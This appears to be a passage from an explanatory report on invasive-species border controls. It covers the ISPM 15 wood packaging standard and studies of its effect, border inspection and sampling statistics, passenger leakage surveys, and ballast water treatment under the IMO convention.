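Nobody applies to import the beetles that travel inside pallets, so officials can't screen them as they would a garden plant or a biological control agent. Exporters use wood for pallets, crates and dunnage (loose timber that braces cargo) because it is cheap and easy to repair. Much of it is raw timber, and bark beetles and longhorned beetles spend most of their lives under bark or inside wood. About 80% of international consignments include some wood packaging, according to the IPPC's *Prevent. Protect. Sustain* (2023). Many of these consignments contain goods that plant health inspectors would otherwise have no reason to check. In US border records from 1984 to 2008, almost half the infested packaging for which inspectors recorded the goods carried tiles or quarried stone.

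Infestations of the Asian longhorned beetle, discovered in New York in 1996 and Illinois in 1998, prompted the first American rule. From December 1998, the United States required only China to treat its wood packaging. Interceptions in Chinese packaging had climbed rapidly during the 1990s. *Effectiveness of the International Phytosanitary Standard ISPM No. 15* (Haack, Britton and colleagues, 2014) reports that they fell sharply in 1999 but later rose again as imports from China grew.

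Pests also came from countries other than China. Haack's *Exotic bark- and wood-boring Coleoptera in the United States* lists 25 alien species of these beetles first reported in the country between 1985 and 2005. In March 2002, the parties to the IPPC adopted ISPM 15, a common rule for wood packaging.

### One rule for all wood-boring pests

ISPM 15 requires the same treatment for all raw wood packaging more than 6 mm thick, whatever species might be inside. It exempts materials such as plywood, whose manufacture kills pests. Plant health officials normally assess the risk from a particular pest in a particular product from a particular country, but this rarely works for pallets, because firms reuse and repair them for years and the wood's origin is hard to trace. A list of banned beetles would also miss species that nobody has studied.

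The current text, the IPPC's *Regulation of wood packaging material in international trade* (2019), requires manufacturers to use debarked wood. Small patches of bark may remain if they are less than 3 cm wide or cover less than 50 square centimetres. The wood must also go through an approved treatment:

| Treatment | Code on the stamp | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Heat chamber | HT | 56 °C for 30 continuous minutes throughout the wood, including the core |
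| Microwaves or radio waves | DH | 60 °C for one continuous minute throughout the wood, including the surface |
| Methyl bromide gas | MB | At least 24 hours at 10 °C or warmer, with no piece thicker than 20 cm |

The standard also allows fumigation with sulphuryl fluoride. It encourages countries to avoid methyl bromide, which damages the ozone layer, and the European Union no longer uses it on wood packaging.

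The operator of a heat chamber must find its coldest spot and measure the temperature there. If the operator puts sensors in the wood, the standard recommends using at least two and pushing them into the centre, at least 30 cm from the end. It also recommends sealing the drill holes so that hot air can't distort the reading. If the temperature drops too early, the operator must restart or extend the treatment.

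The treated wood then gets a stamp with the IPPC symbol and codes for the country, the firm and the treatment. Importing countries should accept the stamp without a certificate and need a technical justification for demanding more. The stamp remains valid for the life of the pallet unless someone alters it. A repairer who replaces up to about a third of the parts must use treated or processed wood and stamp each treated part. If the repairer replaces more than that, they must remove the old stamps, treat the whole pallet again and restamp it.

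Each country's plant health authority decides which firms may use the stamp, and should supervise or at least audit their work. The main duty therefore falls on the firms that treat and build packaging rather than on the carrier. Importing countries still depend on officials abroad to oversee those firms.

### What US inspectors found before and after

The United States phased in ISPM 15 between September 2005 and July 2006. Haack and colleagues compared infestation before and after, using data from a federal programme that inspects randomly chosen shipments and records even those with no pests. Between October 2003 and September 2009, inspectors examined 34,981 consignments with wood packaging and found live wood-boring insects of concern in 50, or 0.14%.

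The researchers left out of the comparison Canada, whose packaging was exempt, and China, which had been under its own rule since 1998. Mexico supplied 41% of the remaining records, so they ran the analysis with and without it. They also tried two dividing dates, the start of the first phase and the start of the last. For the period after adoption, they counted only stamped packaging.

| Dividing date | Mexico included? | Infested before | Infested after | Decline | P value |
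|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Yes | 12 of 6,327 (0.19%) | 24 of 20,858 (0.12%) | 39% | 0.111 |
| September 2005 | No | 9 of 3,673 (0.25%) | 15 of 12,802 (0.12%) | 52% | 0.067 |
| July 2006 | Yes | 17 of 9,934 (0.17%) | 19 of 17,251 (0.11%) | 36% | 0.124 |
| July 2006 | No | 12 of 6,040 (0.20%) | 12 of 10,435 (0.12%) | 42% | 0.127 |

The P value is the probability of a decline at least as large as the one observed if the standard had made no difference. Only the 52% decline had a P value below the researchers' threshold of 0.1, which is looser than the usual 0.05. The estimates are very imprecise because so few consignments were infested. For the 52% decline, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from a 79% fall to a 9% rise.

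If ISPM 15 had cut infested consignments by 90%, the study would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a statistically significant decline. For a 50% cut, the chance was only 38–62%. The data are therefore strong evidence against a 90% reduction during these years, but they can't reliably distinguish a halving from a much smaller effect. This was disappointing for a standard that originally aimed to "practically eliminate" the risk from most of the pests it targeted. A 2009 revision changed the aim to reducing the risk significantly.

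A similar comparison in Chile found a 47% decline, from 0.181% to 0.096% of consignments, but it wasn't statistically significant either.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

The "before" period probably included a lot of treated wood. New Zealand adopted the standard in 2003, Australia in 2004 and the European Union in 2005, and the United States announced its final rule a year before enforcement began. Shippers often find it easier to use one type of pallet for every destination. For example, by 2009, 24% of Canada's consignments to the United States had stamped packaging, although no rule required it. If many exporters had already switched to treated wood by 2003, the comparison understates the standard's effect.

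A longer baseline might have solved this problem, but the programme only began targeting wood packaging in 2003. Haack and colleagues point to a New Zealand survey from 1989–91 that found live insects in 4.3% of consignments. If that rate was typical, the later American rate is a fall of more than 97%. But other surveys from before the standard found much lower rates, such as 0.67% in New Zealand in 1993 and 0.38% for containers at Australian seaports in 1997–99. The surveys used different methods, so the 4.3% figure is a weak baseline.

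The American data also record only whether a consignment was infested. If treatment reduced the number of beetles in a typical infested consignment from 50 to two, propagule pressure would fall by 96%, but the infestation rate would stay the same.

Many insects arrive even when the infestation rate is low. Haack and colleagues estimated that about 13 million containers with wood packaging entered the United States in 2013. At an infestation rate of 0.1%, 13,000 of them would have carried live wood pests.

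### Later results and enforcement

Haack and other researchers later extended the American comparison to 2020. The longer period tests the current standard better, because the debarking rule dates only from 2009. Haack told the US Forest Service in 2023 that infestation rates had dropped since ISPM 15, but that many countries were still finding live borers.

Recent enforcement figures are harder to interpret. In Britain, the Forestry Commission's *Interceptions of non-compliant solid wood packaging and other material* reports 118 interceptions in the year to March 2024, and the Forestry Commission reports 99 in the following year. Changes in traffic or inspection at a few ports could easily explain this fall, since the percentages for each port imply that interceptions dropped from about 46 to 15 at Grangemouth in Scotland but rose from about 14 to 26 at Felixstowe in eastern England. Packaging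 can also break the rules without containing a live insect.

Enforcement policy affects such counts too. For part of 2025, American customs officers took no action over stamps whose only fault was a missing hyphen, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Suspension of ISPM 15 Hyphen Requirement Ends December 31, 2025*. A fall in recorded violations that year would therefore be weak evidence that fewer beetles were arriving.

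### How live insects get into stamped wood

Some insects may survive a correct treatment. The designers of the heat treatment targeted the pinewood nematode, a microscopic worm that kills pines, and a 2001 draft of the standard acknowledged that some pests tolerate more heat. In several experiments, a few emerald ash borer larvae survived temperatures and times close to the standard's. But none reproduced its requirements exactly, and some measured the temperature of the air or the outer wood instead of the core. In a heat chamber the outer wood gets hotter than the core, so larvae near the surface should receive more heat than the required minimum.

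North American researchers plan to settle this by heating pests from different regions in water baths under a common procedure. Their regional plant protection organisation approved the project in August 2024, according to IFQRG's *Report of the 21st Meeting of the International Forestry Quarantine Research Group* (2024), but work had not begun by November.

Treatment can also fail by accident. Cold pockets form in a badly stacked chamber, and a poorly sealed sensor reads 56 °C before the core of the wood reaches that temperature. Fumigant may not penetrate deeply enough. In one test on green pine logs, lethal concentrations of methyl bromide barely penetrated beyond 10 cm, which is why the standard now bars its use on pieces thicker than 20 cm.

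Other firms cheat by stamping wood they never treated. A firm in the United States that does this risks a fine and suspension from the certification programme.

Finally, insects can infest wood after treatment. Haack and Petrice (2009), in *Bark- and Wood-Borer Colonization of Logs and Lumber After Heat Treatment*, left heat-treated logs and boards in forests and found that several species colonised wood with bark on it and completed their development in it. They had chosen places where they expected many beetles, so the experiment shows that reinfestation is possible but not how often it happens in trade. The experiment helped justify the 2009 limits on bark. According to The Nature Conservancy, storing packaging outdoors or under lights adds to the risk.

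Each explanation should leave different evidence:

| Explanation | What inspectors would expect to find | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Heat tolerance | The same few species surviving, whichever firm treated the wood | Heat infested wood to exactly 56 °C at the core for 30 minutes |
| Failed treatment | Several species in one firm's wood, mostly deep inside thick pieces | Examine the firm's temperature records and test its sensors |
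| Fraud | Live insects at every depth in one firm's wood | Compare the amount of wood stamped with the amount treated |
| Reinfestation | Young insects near remaining bark, of species that live where the packaging was stored | Trace where the packaging has been since treatment |

Inspectors often lack the information they need. The stamp doesn't have to include a treatment date, so they can't tell whether a larva hatched after the treatment. A repaired pallet may have several firms' stamps, and a counterfeiter may use an honest firm's code. Inspectors would also need to record the pest's species, its depth in the wood and the code on the infested piece. In June 2025, APHIS launched a public dashboard that combines inspection results with the certification of treatment firms, which may make it easier to spot firms with repeated problems (APHIS, 2025).

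The remedies differ too. Hotter treatment would kill tolerant insects, but it would do nothing about a firm that never turns on its kiln.

### Whether treatment is worth the cost

Leung, Springborn and colleagues (2014), in *Pathway-level risk analysis*, estimated the costs and benefits of ISPM 15 for the United States up to 2050. Their model extends the simple formula for arrivals to many species at once:

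E = Σ fᵢ (1 − e^(−α nᵢ X))

Here E is the expected number of species that establish, fᵢ is the number of species in group i, and nᵢ is that group's relative arrival rate. X is total trade since 1909, scaled so that trade from 1909 to 2008 equals 1. α is set at 2.3 to match past establishments. The pool contained 6,817 species of wood borer, most of which rarely travel.

In the model, arrivals grow in proportion to imports, and ISPM 15 cuts them by 52%, the largest of the four American estimates. An average new pest does $34 million of damage a year, starting ten years after it establishes. This figure covers only losses to timber producers and homeowners. Treatment costs about $1.50 a pallet. Including effects on trade, treatment costs the economy $437 million in the first year and less in the next few years, because a pallet lasts about six years. The model discounts future costs and benefits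 by 3% a year.

Under these assumptions, 314 species would establish without the standard, and treatment prevents 105 of those establishments by 2050. Treatment halves arrivals but prevents only a third of establishments, partly because the species that arrive most often still establish. Annual benefits overtake annual costs in 2016, and cumulative benefits overtake cumulative costs in 2024. By 2050, the net benefit is $11.9 billion.

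The result is much less certain than that figure suggests. Leung and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each of several sets of assumptions:

| What varies in the simulations | Average net benefit | Simulations with a net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Only chance, in which species establish and how much harm they do | $11.9 billion | 89% |
| Chance and the effectiveness of ISPM 15 | $11.2 billion | 79% |
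| Chance, effectiveness, damage and the establishment rate | $9.2 billion | 53% |
| The same, but arrivals grow at a fixed rate instead of with imports | −$2.2 billion | 11% |

In the third row, the median net benefit is only $0.5 billion, below the average because a few disastrous pests pull the average up. Leung and colleagues compare the standard to insurance, which is reasonable when the main benefit is avoiding rare but very expensive invasions.

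A rough estimate from the model's outputs is that the policy would break even if treatment were between 15% and 20% effective, which is well below all four estimates but inside their margins of error. In the worst simulations, treatment prevents almost no damage and the loss is about $4.8 billion, roughly the total cost of the policy. The benefits before costs at 52% effectiveness are therefore about $16.7 billion. At 36%, the lowest of the American estimates, the net benefit would still be about $6–7 billion.

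The result depends more on the assumed growth in arrivals than on the exact effectiveness of treatment. The pessimistic version fits a steady growth rate to past establishments, so treatment costs rise with imports but the number of beetles doesn't. Leung and colleagues think this understates the benefits, partly because earlier controls had already held down the historical figures. The main version may overstate them, because it applies the 52% reduction to every wood borer, including those that arrive in logs, firewood or live plants, which ISPM 15 doesn't cover. In the European Union's records, 146 of 216 bark beetle interceptions involved timber and bark products, according to *Pest categorisation of non‐EU Scolytinae on non‐coniferous hosts*.

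A country could avoid the problem of failed treatment by refusing raw wood packaging. Pallet Enterprise's *A Bug's Life* reports that Gary Lovett, who led a study at the Cary Institute, an American ecological research centre, put the benefit of switching to other materials at $36 billion through 2050. The magazine, which serves the pallet industry, expects that other countries would respond to an American ban with similar bans.

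## Inspecting goods and passengers at the border

Border officers can open only a small share of what arrives. In May 2026, officers in New Zealand inspected 3,263 of the 69,723 sea containers that arrived, just under 5%, according to *The Border Space* (2026), a Ministry for Primary Industries newsletter about the country's border controls. Officers therefore must choose what to open largely from information they receive in advance.

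### Documents and risk profiles

Plants usually travel with a phytosanitary certificate, in which the exporting country certifies that a consignment is free of regulated pests or has had the treatment the importing country requires. Travellers to New Zealand can declare food, plants and other risk goods online up to 24 hours before they arrive. About 67% did so on 30 June 2025, up from 43.6% a year earlier, according to the New Zealand Customs Service's *Border Processing Levies* (2025).

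Documents can misstate what a package contains. In 2026, New Zealand officers found packages of Indian mangoes, which can carry fruit flies, declared as housewares or clothing. The ministry responded by targeting similar low-value packages until the end of the mango season.

Risk profiling uses past results to choose which arrivals to inspect more closely. From 2001, Australian border officers had to screen at least 81% of arriving passengers. Australia adopted risk profiling partly because traffic grew while funding stayed flat, so it could no longer afford to screen that large a share. The government had dropped such fixed targets by 2012, according to *Efficacy and adequacy of department's X-ray scanning and detector dog screening techniques* (2022), a report by the Inspector-General of Biosecurity, who reviews Australia's biosecurity controls.

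A profile can miss a pest that arrives in an unexpected way. The khapra beetle, a serious pest of stored grain, got past the Australian border in 2007, 2016 and 2018. Each time it came in goods that officers didn't normally check, from a port with no record of the beetle. Investigators concluded that it probably came from a shipping container that had earlier carried infested cargo, which no importer's declaration would have revealed.

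The remedy is to check some low-risk arrivals at random. Australia does this for sea containers, and found a breach of the rules in 13% of the consignments it checked, according to the Inspector-General of Biosecurity's *Pest and disease interceptions and incursions in Australia* (2019). As with wood packaging, a breach needn't involve a live pest. Because of staff shortages, officers carried out only a third of the planned checks in 2017 and 2018, which left the department with much less evidence about whether its profiles worked.

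### How many units to check

Once officers have chosen a consignment, they usually examine a sample of it. ISPM 31, the plant health standard on sampling, sets out the statistics. Suppose a share p of the units in a large consignment is infested and an inspector examines n units at random. The chance of finding at least one infested unit has the same form as the earlier formula for establishment:

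P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An inspector needs to check 598 units to have a 95% chance of detecting an infestation in 0.5% of units, because the chance of missing it in n units, (0.995)^n, must be no more than 0.05.

In a large consignment, the required sample hardly depends on the consignment's size. An inspector needs to sample about 598 cuttings whether the shipment contains 100,000 or a million. Small consignments need somewhat smaller samples, such as 450 for 1,000 units, because each clean unit the inspector removes raises the infested share of those left.

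A rule to inspect a fixed percentage of each consignment gives very uneven protection. If 0.5% of units are infested, a 2% sample has about a 99% chance of detecting the infestation in a consignment of 50,000 units, but only about a 10% chance in a consignment of 1,000. An exporter could exploit this rule by splitting a large shipment into small ones.

The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every infested unit. If inspectors notice only a share e of them, p becomes e × p. The table shows what happens to the 598-unit sample when they notice half:

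| Share of units infested | Chance of detection if inspectors notice every infested unit | Chance if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 95% |

Inspectors who notice only half the infested units they examine would have to examine 1,197 units instead of 598 to have a 95% chance of detecting an infestation that affects 0.5% of a large consignment. Larger samples can't help with a fungus that has no visible symptoms yet, because inspectors would notice almost none of the infected units.

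An infested consignment can pass inspection. If 100 plants in a shipment of 100,000 are infested, even a perfect inspector who samples 598 plants will miss all the infested ones 55% of the time.

Inspectors also find it much quicker to open a few boxes than to pick plants from throughout a shipment, but this can make the calculated chance of detection far too high. Suppose the 100,000 plants come in 1,000 boxes of 100, and 500 infested plants fill five of the boxes. An inspector who opens six boxes and examines all 600 plants has only about a 3% chance of finding the infestation, although the formula gives 95%.

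### X-rays, dogs and searches

X-ray machines let officers look inside luggage and parcels without opening them. They are poor at finding small quantities of seed, and an operator has to recognise each suspicious shape. Australia has tried 3D scanners that should eventually detect fruit, meat and plants automatically. Its agriculture department said early results showed two to three times as many detections as dogs and ordinary X-rays combined. The Inspector-General of Biosecurity found the analysis not rigorous enough, and pointed out that officers were using the new machines much like the old ones because the automatic detection wasn't ready.

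Dogs can quickly screen a queue of people and move between an airport, a port and a mail centre in one shift. Australia trains them on seven groups of targets, such as fresh fruit, meat and eggs, which lets them recognise more than 250 kinds of goods. It doesn't train them to find canned food, because they would learn the smell of the can.

Dogs found 53% of the undeclared meat that Australian officers intercepted between 2012 and 2017, and X-rays found 32%. These shares partly reflect which bags officers sent to dogs or X-rays, so they don't show which method works better on the same bag.

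Tasmania is free of several pests found on the Australian mainland, including two damaging fruit flies, and it checks passengers from other states. Moran, Hanea and Robinson analysed 59,917 domestic flights into the island between January 2019 and September 2023 in *Border biosecurity interceptions for air passengers*. The flights carried more than 6.5 million passengers, and officers made 66,675 interceptions. Each kind of item carried by each passenger was counted as a separate interception. About two thirds of the interceptions were of fruit or other goods that could harbour fruit flies.

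After adjusting for the airport, the flight's route, and the number of passengers and bag searches, the researchers estimated 0.88 interceptions per flight with one dog and handler, compared with 0.50 with one inspector, an increase of 76%. Most of the difference came from goods that passengers hadn't declared. Other statistical models gave similar results. But managers didn't assign dogs to flights at random, so some of the difference could be because they sent dogs to flights they expected to be riskier.

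When an X-ray or a dog flags a bag, an officer searches it. Goods that break the rules may be treated, sent back or destroyed, depending on the risk and what the importer is willing to pay for. In April 2026, a live cockroach ran out of a stack of hardwood from Guyana during an inspection in northern New Zealand. The timber spent more than 17 hours in a kiln at 70 °C before release.

### Why interception counts don't measure risk

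Agencies often publish the number of pests they intercept, and a rising number can mean more pests or better inspection. Roughly,

Interceptions = infested consignments × share inspected × share of infestations noticed

Suppose 10,000 infested consignments arrive in one year, and officers inspect 10% of them and notice half the infestations. They record 500 interceptions. The next year only 5,000 infested consignments arrive, but officers inspect 30% of them and again notice half the infestations. They record 750 interceptions, 50% more than the year before, even though half as many infested consignments arrived.

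Inspection effort can change considerably over time. The number of detector dogs at Australian airports fell from 80 in 2012 to 36 in 2019, according to *55pc drop in detection dogs punctures Federal Govt biosecurity claims* (Nason, 2019). In New Zealand, officers sent 4,453 mail items for further inspection in May 2026, up from 1,791 a year earlier, yet the number they treated or destroyed fell from 235 to 92. The mail may have become cleaner, or officers may have been choosing parcels less well.

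Border counts can also change because recording practices change. New Zealand's count of dead brown marmorated stink bugs, a crop pest that shelters in cargo, fell from 1,341 in one season to 514 in the next, after officers stopped sending every suspected dead bug for identification, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *The Border Space* (2026). The count of live bugs, which matter more, rose from 40 to 62.

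Interception records also over-represent species that inspectors can see. Insects, spiders and flowering plants made up almost 90% of Australia's interceptions between 2014 and 2017. But plant diseases, mainly fungi, accounted for about two thirds of the plant pests that got into the country and spread from the goods they came on. An agency that planned its defences from interceptions alone would neglect these diseases.

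Interception records are more useful when combined across countries. In 2021, the ecologist Rebecca Turner and colleagues pooled about 1.9 million insect interceptions from nine regions between 1995 and 2019. The records included 8,716 species, which the researchers estimated to be a small fraction of those travelling. Species that inspectors often found in one region also tended to be found often in others, even though inspection methods differed. This suggests that the counts partly reflect which insects travel most, so they are better for ranking species than for judging whether the danger is growing.

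### What passengers still carry after the checks

A random survey after clearance measures what inspection misses. Officers stop a random sample of people who have passed every control and search them thoroughly. The share still carrying risk goods is the leakage rate, which doesn't rise just because officers searched more bags at the ordinary controls.

New Zealand has relied on such surveys since about 2008, when the government stopped requiring officers to search or X-ray the bags of every eligible New Zealand and Australian passenger. Rural News Group (2013) reported that, in return, the ministry had to show that 98.5% of all passengers complied with the rules by the time they left the airport.

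The 2024/25 survey covered 13,316 passengers at four airports and found that 98.94% complied, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *The Border Space* (2025). Leakage was therefore 1.06%. Officers screened 6.48 million passengers that year, excluding those on cruise ships, so the total is

6,480,000 × 0.0106 ≈ 69,000 passengers

Allowing only for sampling error, the estimate ranges from about 57,000 to 80,000 passengers. The number of risk items would be higher, because some passengers carry several. If the target had been met exactly, about 97,000 passengers with risk goods would have got through.

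Most of those goods were probably harmless, since few apples contain fruit fly larvae. For items the ministry rates as high risk, such as those linked to foot-and-mouth disease or fruit flies, compliance was 99.71%, which means about 19,000 passengers a year did not comply. To estimate the risk of invasion, researchers would also need to know how many of the items carried live pests. The survey also misses anything a thorough search can't find, such as fungal spores on clothing.

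The compliance rate is near 99% largely because most passengers carry nothing of concern to begin with. During the summer of 2024–25, officers seized declared goods from about 8 passengers in every 1,000 and undeclared goods from 1.7. The survey implies that another 10.6 per 1,000 left the airport with risk goods. If the two sets of figures count the same kinds of goods, and summer was typical of the year, about 20 passengers per 1,000 reached the controls with risk goods. The compliance rate would then have been around 98% even if officers had seized nothing, provided passengers had behaved the same way.

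On these figures, the controls dealt with nearly half of the passengers who had risk goods. But assuming that everyone they missed had declared nothing, they caught only about one in seven of the passengers who hadn't declared such goods.

The surveys do show a large improvement over the longer term. Compliance was 95.3% in 2012, according to KVH's *MPI reports passenger compliance up* (2021), a notice from the kiwifruit industry's biosecurity body, which credits stricter auditing for the rise since then. Leakage has fallen by more than three quarters since 2012, with most of the drop occurring by 2017/18, when compliance reached 98.70%, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *The Border Space* (2024). The increase from 98.77% in 2023/24 to 98.94% a year later could be due to chance, if the two samples were of similar size.

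Surveys can also test risk profiling. At Auckland, officers sent 71.1% of passengers to an express lane in the summer of 2025–26 because they seemed low-risk. Express lane passengers had a compliance rate of 98.98% in the 2024/25 survey, almost the same as the overall rate. The ministry concludes that faster processing doesn't compromise biosecurity. The result is reassuring, but because the lane's compliance rate is only about average, it would account for about two thirds of the passengers who left with risk goods if 70% of passengers nationwide used it.

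Cruise passengers are less likely to carry undeclared risk goods. In the 2025–26 season, officers surveyed 3,593 passengers and crew and found three with such goods, including two jars of honey and a salmon bagel. At that rate, about 130 of the season's almost 161,000 passengers would have taken undeclared risk goods ashore. Because the survey found only three people with such goods, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 390.

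### How much routine plant inspection misses

Live plants are riskier than food forgotten in a passenger's bag, because any pest on them arrives with a food supply. They were the most likely route for nearly 70% of the damaging forest insects and diseases that established in the United States between 1860 and 2006. By 2010 the country had about 65 full-time inspectors for imported plants, or one for every 43 million plants a year. To check every plant, each inspector would have had to examine about six per second throughout a 2,000-hour working year.

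APHIS can estimate what these inspectors miss because it also runs Agriculture Quarantine Inspection Monitoring (AQIM), the random-inspection programme behind the American wood packaging figures. Under AQIM, inspectors examine each shipment more thoroughly than usual. Researchers compared the two kinds of inspection for 24 commonly imported groups of plants in the fiscal year 2009:

| | Shipments inspected | Shipments with reportable pests | Share |
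|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | 24,781 | 810 | 3.3% |
| AQIM | 996 | 118 | 11.9% |

If 11.9% of shipments were infested, routine inspection missed 72% of the infested ones. The missed shipments made up about 8.6% of all arrivals, or more than 2,100 in a year. Allowing for sampling error in the AQIM rate, inspectors missed between about 67% and 76% of infested shipments.

The comparison is credible mainly because the same inspectors did both jobs, so the difference is unlikely to come from their skill. They had more time for each AQIM shipment. However, AQIM ran at only seven of the 17 inspection stations. If those seven received more infested or diseased plants than the others, the comparison would exaggerate the share missed. But even a thorough inspection misses eggs inside a stem and diseases without symptoms, which would make the true share higher.

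Many of the pests were common sap-sucking insects, so an infested shipment may not do serious harm. But stopping 28% of infested shipments does little to keep out a species that arrives often. In the earlier example of 5,000 arrivals, it would lower the chance of establishment only from 99.3% to 97.3%.

### Deterrence, information and pressure on exporters

Inspection would achieve more than these figures suggest if it discouraged people from bringing risk goods. New Zealand fined 2,767 air passengers in the summer of 2025–26, out of about 3,400 caught with undeclared goods, and a typical fine was NZ$400. With a one-in-seven chance of being caught, the average passenger carrying undeclared goods could expect to lose about NZ$45, far more than a piece of fruit is worth. But fines don't deter passengers who have forgotten what they are carrying, and forgetting is a common excuse. Reminders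 and disposal bins are probably more useful for these travellers than a larger fine.

There is little direct evidence of deterrence. In Tasmania, passengers declared more goods on flights where officers searched more bags, and Moran and colleagues take this as a sign that searches encourage honesty. But declarations could also prompt searches, for example when a passenger declares an apple. Australian officials have argued that seeing a dog makes travellers more careful, but the Inspector-General of Biosecurity found no data to support this.

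A trial could settle whether the sight of dogs deters passengers from carrying undeclared goods. Officers would put dogs in view on randomly chosen days, keep everything else the same, and search a random sample of passengers before the controls. They would then compare the share carrying undeclared goods on days with and without dogs.

The case for inspection as a source of information is stronger. In June 2026, New Zealand used its seizure records to design advertising for travellers from China, the Philippines and India, featuring the foods that officers most often took from each group. Random inspections are even more valuable, because they are the only way to learn that a supposedly safe route has become dangerous. They are also easy to cut when budgets are tight, as Australia did with its container checks, because the lost information doesn't show up in any count of pests found.

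Inspection also pressures businesses that handle goods to follow the rules. New Zealand now audits compliant cargo facilities half as often as before and non-compliant ones twice as often, so facilities with a good record face less disruption. The share of facilities that met the rules rose from 79% to 92% in two years. The ministry credits the new approach, though it had no comparison group to rule out other causes.

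An exporter's incentive to prevent infestations depends on the chance of detection and the cost of rejection. Suppose a nursery loses $20,000 when officers reject a shipment. If they detect 28% of infested shipments, sending one costs the nursery $5,600 on average, so it should be willing to spend up to that amount to prevent an infestation. If officers detected 80%, the figure would be $16,000. Even imperfect inspection can therefore make cleaner production worthwhile, if the exporter learns what officers found. The Inspector-General of Biosecurity urged Australia to report interceptions promptly to importers and exporting countries so they could fix the problem before the next shipment.

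## Treating ballast water: the convention, its discharge standard and its results

Border officers can't search the thousands of tonnes of water in a ship's ballast tanks. Ships carry this water because an unloaded ship floats too high, which makes it less stable in waves and may lift its propeller partly out of the sea. The crew pumps harbour water into the tanks after unloading and pumps it out wherever the ship next takes on cargo. Ports that export ore, coal or grain receive a lot of ballast water because many ships arrive there without cargo.

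Gratings over a ship's ballast intake keep out large fish but let in plankton, algae, bacteria and the larvae of mussels and crabs. The pumps also draw in mud, which may contain dormant eggs. Many organisms die in the dark tanks during the voyage. The ship then discharges the survivors together in another harbour, where conditions may be much like those they left.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the Ballast Water Management Convention in 2004. The convention could take effect only after 30 countries with 35% of the world's merchant tonnage had joined, so it didn't come into force until 8 September 2017. Its D-1 standard requires ships to exchange their ballast water at sea, and its D-2 standard limits the number of living organisms in the water they discharge. The convention doesn't cover hull fouling, which carries many of the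 same species.

### Exchanging water at sea

Under D-1, a ship replaces its coastal ballast water with ocean water, if possible at least 200 nautical miles from land and in water at least 200 metres deep. Few organisms can survive in both a harbour and the open ocean.

The ship must replace at least 95% of the water. The crew can empty each tank and refill it, or pump ocean water through a full tank until it overflows. If the new water mixes perfectly with the old, the share of old water left after pumping through V tank volumes is

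Share left = e^(−V)

Pumping three tank volumes of new water through a tank leaves about 5% of the old water, and the convention accepts three volumes as meeting the standard. Replacing 95% of the water doesn't necessarily remove 95% of the organisms, because water mixes poorly around a tank's corners and internal ribs, and mud stays on the bottom.

A captain may also skip exchange if it would endanger the ship, for example in bad weather, and a ship on a short coastal voyage may never get far enough from land to do it. The IMO therefore treated exchange (the D-1 standard) as a temporary measure while ships installed treatment equipment.

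### The limit on living organisms

D-2 sets five limits. The first two depend on an organism's smallest dimension, measured in micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre):

| Organisms | Limit in discharged water |
|---|---|
| 50 µm or more, mostly small animals | Fewer than 10 viable organisms per cubic metre |
| 10 µm to just under 50 µm, mostly single-celled algae | Fewer than 10 viable organisms per millilitre |
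| Toxic cholera bacteria | Fewer than 1 colony-forming unit per 100 millilitres |
| *E. coli* | Fewer than 250 colony-forming units per 100 millilitres |
| Intestinal enterococci | Fewer than 100 colony-forming units per 100 millilitres |

A colony-forming unit is a cell or clump that grows into a colony in the laboratory. The last two groups of bacteria are common signs of sewage. A viable organism is one that can still reproduce.

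Like the wood packaging standard, D-2 applies whatever species are present, so nobody has to identify them before deciding whether a ship may discharge its water. The drawback is that ten larvae of a harmful mussel count the same as ten harmless water fleas.

The standard also limits the concentration of organisms but not their total number. A large bulk carrier that discharges 50,000 cubic metres could legally release almost 500,000 of the larger organisms in one visit. A busy port can therefore receive many organisms even from ships that obey the rules.

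New ships had to meet D-2 when the convention took effect. Older ships had until a scheduled survey to comply, and the final deadline for all ships was 8 September 2024.

### Treatment systems and the people who check them

Most ships meet D-2 with a treatment system built into the ballast pipes. Water first passes through a filter, which catches larger organisms and flushes them back into the harbour where the ship is taking on water. The system then disinfects the filtered water, usually with ultraviolet light or chlorine.

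Ultraviolet light damages DNA, so an organism may survive for a while but be unable to reproduce. The light penetrates poorly through muddy or stained water. Ships that use it usually treat the water again during discharge, because organisms can recover or multiply in the tanks. Chlorine keeps working inside the tank, and many ships make it by passing an electric current through seawater, which is harder in fresh water. The crew must neutralise any remaining chlorine before discharge so that it doesn't poison life in the harbour.

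A manufacturer has to obtain type approval, a government's certification of a design, before ships can use a system to comply with D-2. Approval involves tests on land and aboard a ship. The land tests must use water with at least 100,000 larger organisms per cubic metre, so a system has to remove more than 99.99% of them to pass. When a shipyard installs the system, a further test checks that the individual unit works.

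The government of the country where the ship is registered, or a company acting for it, surveys the ship regularly and issues its certificate. Officials in the ports the ship visits can also inspect it, normally starting with the certificate, the ballast management plan and the record of when the crew took on, treated and discharged water. If something looks wrong, they can examine the treatment system and take a quick sample, followed by a full laboratory analysis.

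Full sampling of ballast water is slow because an inspector has to filter a cubic metre or more during discharge and find the few organisms that are still alive. The ship has usually emptied its tanks by the time a laboratory has the results. Most port checks therefore show only whether the ship has the right equipment and paperwork.

### Results from ten working ships

Most studies of working ships have sampled only the discharged water, which doesn't show how much the treatment achieved. Casas-Monroy, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ballast water management systems in the Great Lakes*, sampled the same tanks before and after treatment. They collected 11 pairs of samples from ten ships in the Great Lakes and St Lawrence River in 2019 and 2022. Nine ships used ultraviolet light and one used chlorine, and all filtered the water first.

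The researchers sampled each discharge for 45 to 60 minutes, analysed the water within six hours and counted the larger organisms under a microscope. They considered an animal alive if it moved, either on its own or after being poked with an insect pin.

Treatment removed more than 99% of the larger organisms in every test and more than 98% of the smaller ones. All 11 discharges met the limit for smaller organisms. The results for larger organisms were worse:

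| Where the ship loaded the water | Filter mesh (µm) | Larger organisms per cubic metre before treatment | After treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton, Ontario | 20 | 107,577 | 803 |
| Calumet River, Illinois | 40 | 101,039 | 293 |
| Hamilton | 50 | 41,100 | 86 |
| Hamilton | 40 | 19,447 | 73 |
| Hamilton | 40 | 2,168 | 12 |
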